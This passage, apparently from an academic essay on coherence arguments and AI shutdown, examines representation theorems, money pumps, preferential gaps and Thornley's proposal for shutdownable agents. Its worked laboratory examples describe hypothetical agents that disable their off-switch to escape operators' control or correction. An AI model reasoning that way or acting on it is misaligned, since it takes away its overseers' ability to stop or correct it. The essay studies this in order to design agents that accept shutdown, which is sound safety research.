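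Bales also doubts the second step. To exploit an agent's preferences, someone has to know them and control the goods in question, and an adversary who can do that could probably just lie to the agent instead. Companies whose boards vote by majority can have cyclic preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Training for consistency also uses effort that could improve other skills, and maximising expected utility exactly over finely described options takes an infeasible amount of computation. Bales concludes that training may move agents closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in situations they are likely to meet, without making them do it perfectly.

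The best reply is that if training grades results, it penalises any strategy that wastes resources by going round in circles, even if nobody exploits the agent. This is convincing for the kinds of waste that training measures. But it gives the agent no reason to have a settled view on comparisons that don't affect its score, and completeness requires a settled view on every comparison.

### Any behaviour maximises something

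Even if we grant the first three steps, the fourth doesn't follow. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, describes a utility function that any given policy maximises. Let $h$ be the history so far and $\pi$ the policy, and at each step let

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches maximises this function if $\pi$ is its pattern of twitches.

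The construction needs a small change when actions affect how long the agent runs. Suppose $\pi$ lets the operators shut the agent down at the first step, scoring 1 in total. If the agent disabled the switch instead, it would score 0 for that step, but it could then follow $\pi$ for nine more steps and score 9 in total. The score therefore has to stay at 0 after the first departure from $\pi$. With that change, an agent that accepts shutdown can be represented as maximising expected utility just as well as one that resists it.

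We can redescribe the victim of the money pump in the same way, as an agent that wanted to pay three cents to cycle through the three jobs. The axioms still forbid some rankings of lotteries over whole histories. But an agent makes each choice at a different point in its history, so an observer who sees only those choices never has to conclude that the agent has broken an axiom.

If we restrict what the agent can care about, the claim that it maximizes utility again rules out some policies. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns values only to final states. In its proof, an agent counts as preferring one final state to another if its policy reaches the first when it could have reached the second. If these preferences contain no cycle, we can list the states in order of preference and use each one's place in the list as its value. In the laboratory, no such values would fit a policy that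 chose "catalogued" over "translated", "translated" over "off" and "off" over "catalogued".

This domain gives predictions, but we need a reason to think that agents care only about final states. The laboratory's second agent, which leaves its switch alone because it dislikes working beyond its operators' reach, has consistent preferences, so we cannot infer from coherence alone whether an AI agent will resemble it or the first agent. Training might provide a reason, if developers reward results and ignore how an agent gets them. This is plausible, but it is a claim about developers and learning algorithms, and a representation theorem provides no evidence for it.

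Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's argument misses that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Grace also thinks an agent's behaviour should be compared with the preferences it actually has, not with preferences an observer could invent to fit it. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for something no better than it had for $5. If the assistant really wants the user to have both money and a good membership but weighs them inconsistently, then it and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

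Grace guesses that such changes usually leave an agent wanting much the same things as before but wasting less effort, and so make it more goal-directed. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's example. Her criticism of the purely logical argument seems right. But if the changes roughly preserve what the agent cares about, an inconsistent agent that minds disabling its switch will still mind once it is consistent, so how much power a coherent agent seeks still depends on what it cared about before it became coherent.

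### Are the derived utilities the agent's own?

Grace's reply relies on the difference between the preferences inside an agent and those an observer attributes to it, which also matters for the numbers that a representation theorem produces. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory also fits a rival theory that gives it different beliefs. The rival theory replaces every probability $p$ with $b=9p+1$, so a 30 per cent chance of a press becomes 3.7, a 70 per cent chance of no press becomes 7.3, and certainty becomes 10. These aren't probabilities on any scale, since 3.7 and 7.3 add up to 11 rather than 10. But if the agent scores an act by subtracting 1 from each $b$, multiplying by the utility and adding the results, leaving the switch alone scores 6.3 and disabling it scores 5.4, which is nine times the usual 0.7 and 0.6. The agent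 makes the same choices under both theories, so its choices alone can't show that it has probabilities rather than Zynda's numbers.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg criticise the assumption that the probabilities in a representation match the agent's real degrees of belief. They also argue that if having certain utilities just means having preferences that fit them, then "maximise your expected utility" gives an agent no guidance, because an agent that seems to disobey doesn't have those utilities.

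This matters little if we only want to summarize choices we have already observed, but it matters more if we use the summary to predict new behavior. Gallow's result about goal preservation concerns an agent that judges possible futures by its present desires. If the utility function is only our description of a large table of responses, there may be nothing in the agent that does any judging, and its response to an offer of new goals is one more entry in the table. A planning program that stores utilities and calculates with them has utilities in a fuller sense, but we would learn this by examining the program and would not need a theorem about its preferences.

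### Starting from beliefs and desires

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses the usual order by taking probabilities and utilities as given and asking which preferences they require. The theory begins with a dominance principle that covers only the clearest cases of one act being better than another. It then adds cases where the agent ought to be indifferent. If the agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C.

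Suppose three states are equally likely, and that swapping an act's utilities between them makes no difference to how good the act is. Act A has utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in the three states, and act B has 0.4, 0 and 0.9. Neither act is better in every state, but if we rearrange B's utilities as 0.9, 0.4 and 0, A is better in every state. The agent should therefore prefer A to B, and we can conclude this without calculating an average.

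Swaps alone don't yield all of expected utility theory. To get the rest, we might add the principle that gaining 0.1 utility in one state makes up for losing 0.1 in an equally likely state. Someone who thinks that agents may care about risk for its own sake can reject this principle and keep everything before it. Easwaran regards this as an advantage, because a problem with one principle doesn't mean starting again. We have to check that each new principle doesn't reverse any earlier preference. With some natural assumptions, the theory eventually gives all the preferences that expected utility theory requires, and some more in cases where expected utilities don't exist.

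Easwaran rejects a more familiar defence, that maximising expected utility almost certainly gives good results over a long series of choices. A good series can contain bad individual choices, and no finite series guarantees a good result. These objections apply directly to attempts to seize power or escape shutdown, which an agent might make only once.

This approach suits Gallow's model, which also begins with probabilities and desires. But the approach covers only how an agent that has them ought to choose. It doesn't establish whether training will produce an agent that has them, or one that chooses as it ought. It also leaves some pairs of acts unranked. Easwaran leaves open whether further principles would rank them or whether some options, like a life in the army and a life in the priesthood, can't be compared.

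### What this costs results about random goals

In Jeffrey's theory, preferences usually fit several combinations of probabilities and desirabilities. Gallow's bias towards acts that leave less to chance, as measured by the sum of squared probabilities, depends on which combination we use.

Suppose the switch is hard to disable. The agent has a 70 per cent chance of finishing its work if it leaves the switch alone, and only a 40 per cent chance if it tries to disable it and risks being caught. Finishing has a desirability of 1 and being stopped has −1, whichever act led to it. The agent thinks it is 1/3 likely to leave the switch alone and 2/3 likely to try to disable it, which makes the desirability of its overall situation 0. Now apply one of Bolker's transformations, subtracting from each proposition's probability 0.4 times the product of its probability and desirability. The desirability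 of finishing becomes 1.67 and that of being stopped becomes −0.71. Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, but the probabilities change:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing if the agent leaves the switch alone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chance of finishing if it tries to disable the switch | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Sum of squares for leaving it alone | 0.58 | 0.50 |
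| Sum of squares for trying to disable it | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Leaving the switch alone leaves less to chance on the first description, while trying to disable it leaves less to chance on the second. If there is a third option with a desirability of 0, Gallow's bias therefore favours different acts on the two descriptions, although they describe an agent with the same preferences. This doesn't undermine Gallow's proof, because he specifies the probabilities before drawing the desires. But anyone who wants to justify those probabilities by Bolker's theorem would need further assumptions, such as Joyce's axioms.

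If preferences are more basic than utilities, perhaps we should draw preference orderings at random instead. But treating all consistent orderings as equally likely isn't neutral either. With three certain results, "catalogued", "translated" and "off", there are six strict orderings, and each result comes first in two of them. Now add a lottery with an even chance of "catalogued" and "off". It has to rank between those two, which leaves eight orderings of the four options:

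- "translated" comes first in two of them;
- "catalogued" comes first in three;
- "off" comes first in three.

The probability that translating is best has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the new option can never be best. With seven different lotteries between "catalogued" and "off", it would be 1/10. If we instead draw the utilities of the three results from one distribution, the probability is 1/3 however many lotteries we add.

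The lopsidedness comes from the list of options. Swapping "translated" and "off" turns the lottery into one between "catalogued" and "translated", which isn't on the list. If the agent ranks every lottery over the three results, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, we can make the same swap in an ordering as in a utility function, so Turner's pairing argument works for orderings too. But there are now infinitely many orderings, so we can't count them. We still have to choose a distribution, as we do with utilities, this time over how close the middle result is to the best. Independent uniform utilities make every position equally likely, while a bell curve makes positions near the middle more likely. In Tarsney's choice between ruling out one outcome and raising one outcome's probability to 3/5, switching from uniform utilities to a bell curve changes the probability of the first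 option from 0.667 to 0.682.

### Agents that do not compare everything

Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness, the axiom that any two options are comparable, even though it has to do something when it faces two options. It can lack a preference between them without being indifferent, and adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one of them once it has an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

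No utility function can represent a preference gap like the one in *Why Not Subagents?*, where an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of those. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both, so pepperoni and mushroom would have equal utility, contradicting the agent's preference for pepperoni.

Agents with gaps in their preferences face a money pump. Suppose the laboratory agent prefers cataloguing 100 samples in a full night to cataloguing 90, but has no preference between either of these and being shut down at midnight with 40 done. It could swap the 100 samples for the early shutdown, and then the early shutdown for the 90, but its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down, which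 rules out the second swap. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the trades in advance, and it can predict its own later choices.

Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for past choices to affect what an agent prefers now. Perhaps it is, but the original argument was a prediction about what capable agents will be like, and an agent can follow such a policy even if it is irrational. The point also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness.

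Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns the idea into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent chooses from the plans still open to it that it now finds acceptable, picking one that it did not previously rank below another plan. Petersen shows that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whatever the size of the decision tree. The agent can still do badly if it is mistaken about which tree it faces, but so can an agent with complete preferences.

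### Thornley's proposal for shutdown

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down. His 2024 theorem about agents that manipulate their shutdown button assumes completeness, so it doesn't apply to an agent with the right gaps. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from the start to its shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. Adding a bonus to one of two trajectories of different lengths must not make the agent prefer either one, however large the bonus is.

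Together with some other conditions, this implies a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. Suppose the laboratory agent wants to catalogue samples, and disabling the switch would take time and cost it ten of them:

| | Chance of shutdown at midnight | Samples if shut down at midnight | Samples if it runs all night |
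|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.30 | 40 | 100 |
| Disable the switch | 0.01 | 30 | 90 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the switch because it expects 89.4 samples if it does and 82 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the midnight figures only with each other, and the all-night figures only with each other. Disabling the switch is worse in both comparisons, so the agent leaves the switch alone, and it doesn't need to care about its operators to do that. The agent can still be useful because it prefers more samples to fewer at each length.

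An agent with no preference between lengths of life would choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown if one option guaranteed a short life and the other a long one. In practice an agent is rarely that certain. When both options leave every length possible, as in the table, what the agent would lose by resisting can determine its choice. If it would lose nothing, it would have no reason not to resist.

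To train such agents, Thornley suggests giving them lower reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, in settings where they can't observe or remember which lengths they chose before. An agent then does best by choosing between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked for some simple reinforcement learning agents. This is encouraging, but those agents are far simpler than one that understands what an off-switch is for.

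A more serious objection is that operators do more than shut agents down. Suppose that if the switch is intact, they will also take the agent off cataloguing for half of its running time, so that it finishes 20 samples by midnight or 50 by morning. If disabling the switch puts the agent entirely beyond their control, it finishes 30 or 90. Resisting is now better whether the agent runs until midnight or until morning, so Thornley's agent resists correction even though it is indifferent to when it is shut down.

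Critics also suspect that gaps won't last, because an agent can do better by planning as if it had filled them. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the agent will run all night and catalogue 90 samples unless it accepts shutdown at midnight with 40. In the second, it will be shut down at midnight with 40 unless it avoids this and catalogues 100 by morning.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
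| Change nothing | Half the time 90 by morning, half the time 40 by midnight |
| Accept shutdown in the first situation, avoid it in the second | Half the time 40 by midnight, half the time 100 by morning |
| Accept shutdown in the first situation only | Always 40 by midnight |
| Avoid shutdown in the second situation only | Always 90 or 100 by morning |

The agent prefers the second plan to the first because the second gives the same chance of each length and more samples. Following the second plan means avoiding shutdown in one of the two situations, as an agent with complete preferences might. But Petersen's rule excludes only the first plan, so the agent can also avoid waste by following the third plan, which never avoids shutdown. An unexploitable agent can therefore keep the gaps in its preferences, but it may not use them as its designers hoped.

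A related argument is that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, we could build an equally capable and probably simpler agent with complete preferences. That may be true, but it doesn't show that training would turn the first agent into the second. It is a better argument against expecting gaps to appear by accident than against trying to create them.

Suppose Thornley's rule holds, and we draw the agent's utilities at random separately for each length. On the coarse description of the laboratory, an ordinary random agent disabled the switch with probability 2/3. If disabling the switch leaves a small chance of being off, the new agent has no preference between disabling it and leaving it alone, because at each length both acts lead to the same outcome, either being off or doing its favourite job. This removes the bias towards survival. But in the example with ten acts that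 used an upgrade and two that didn't, the best act still includes the upgrade with probability 10/12 if all twelve lead to lives of the same length.
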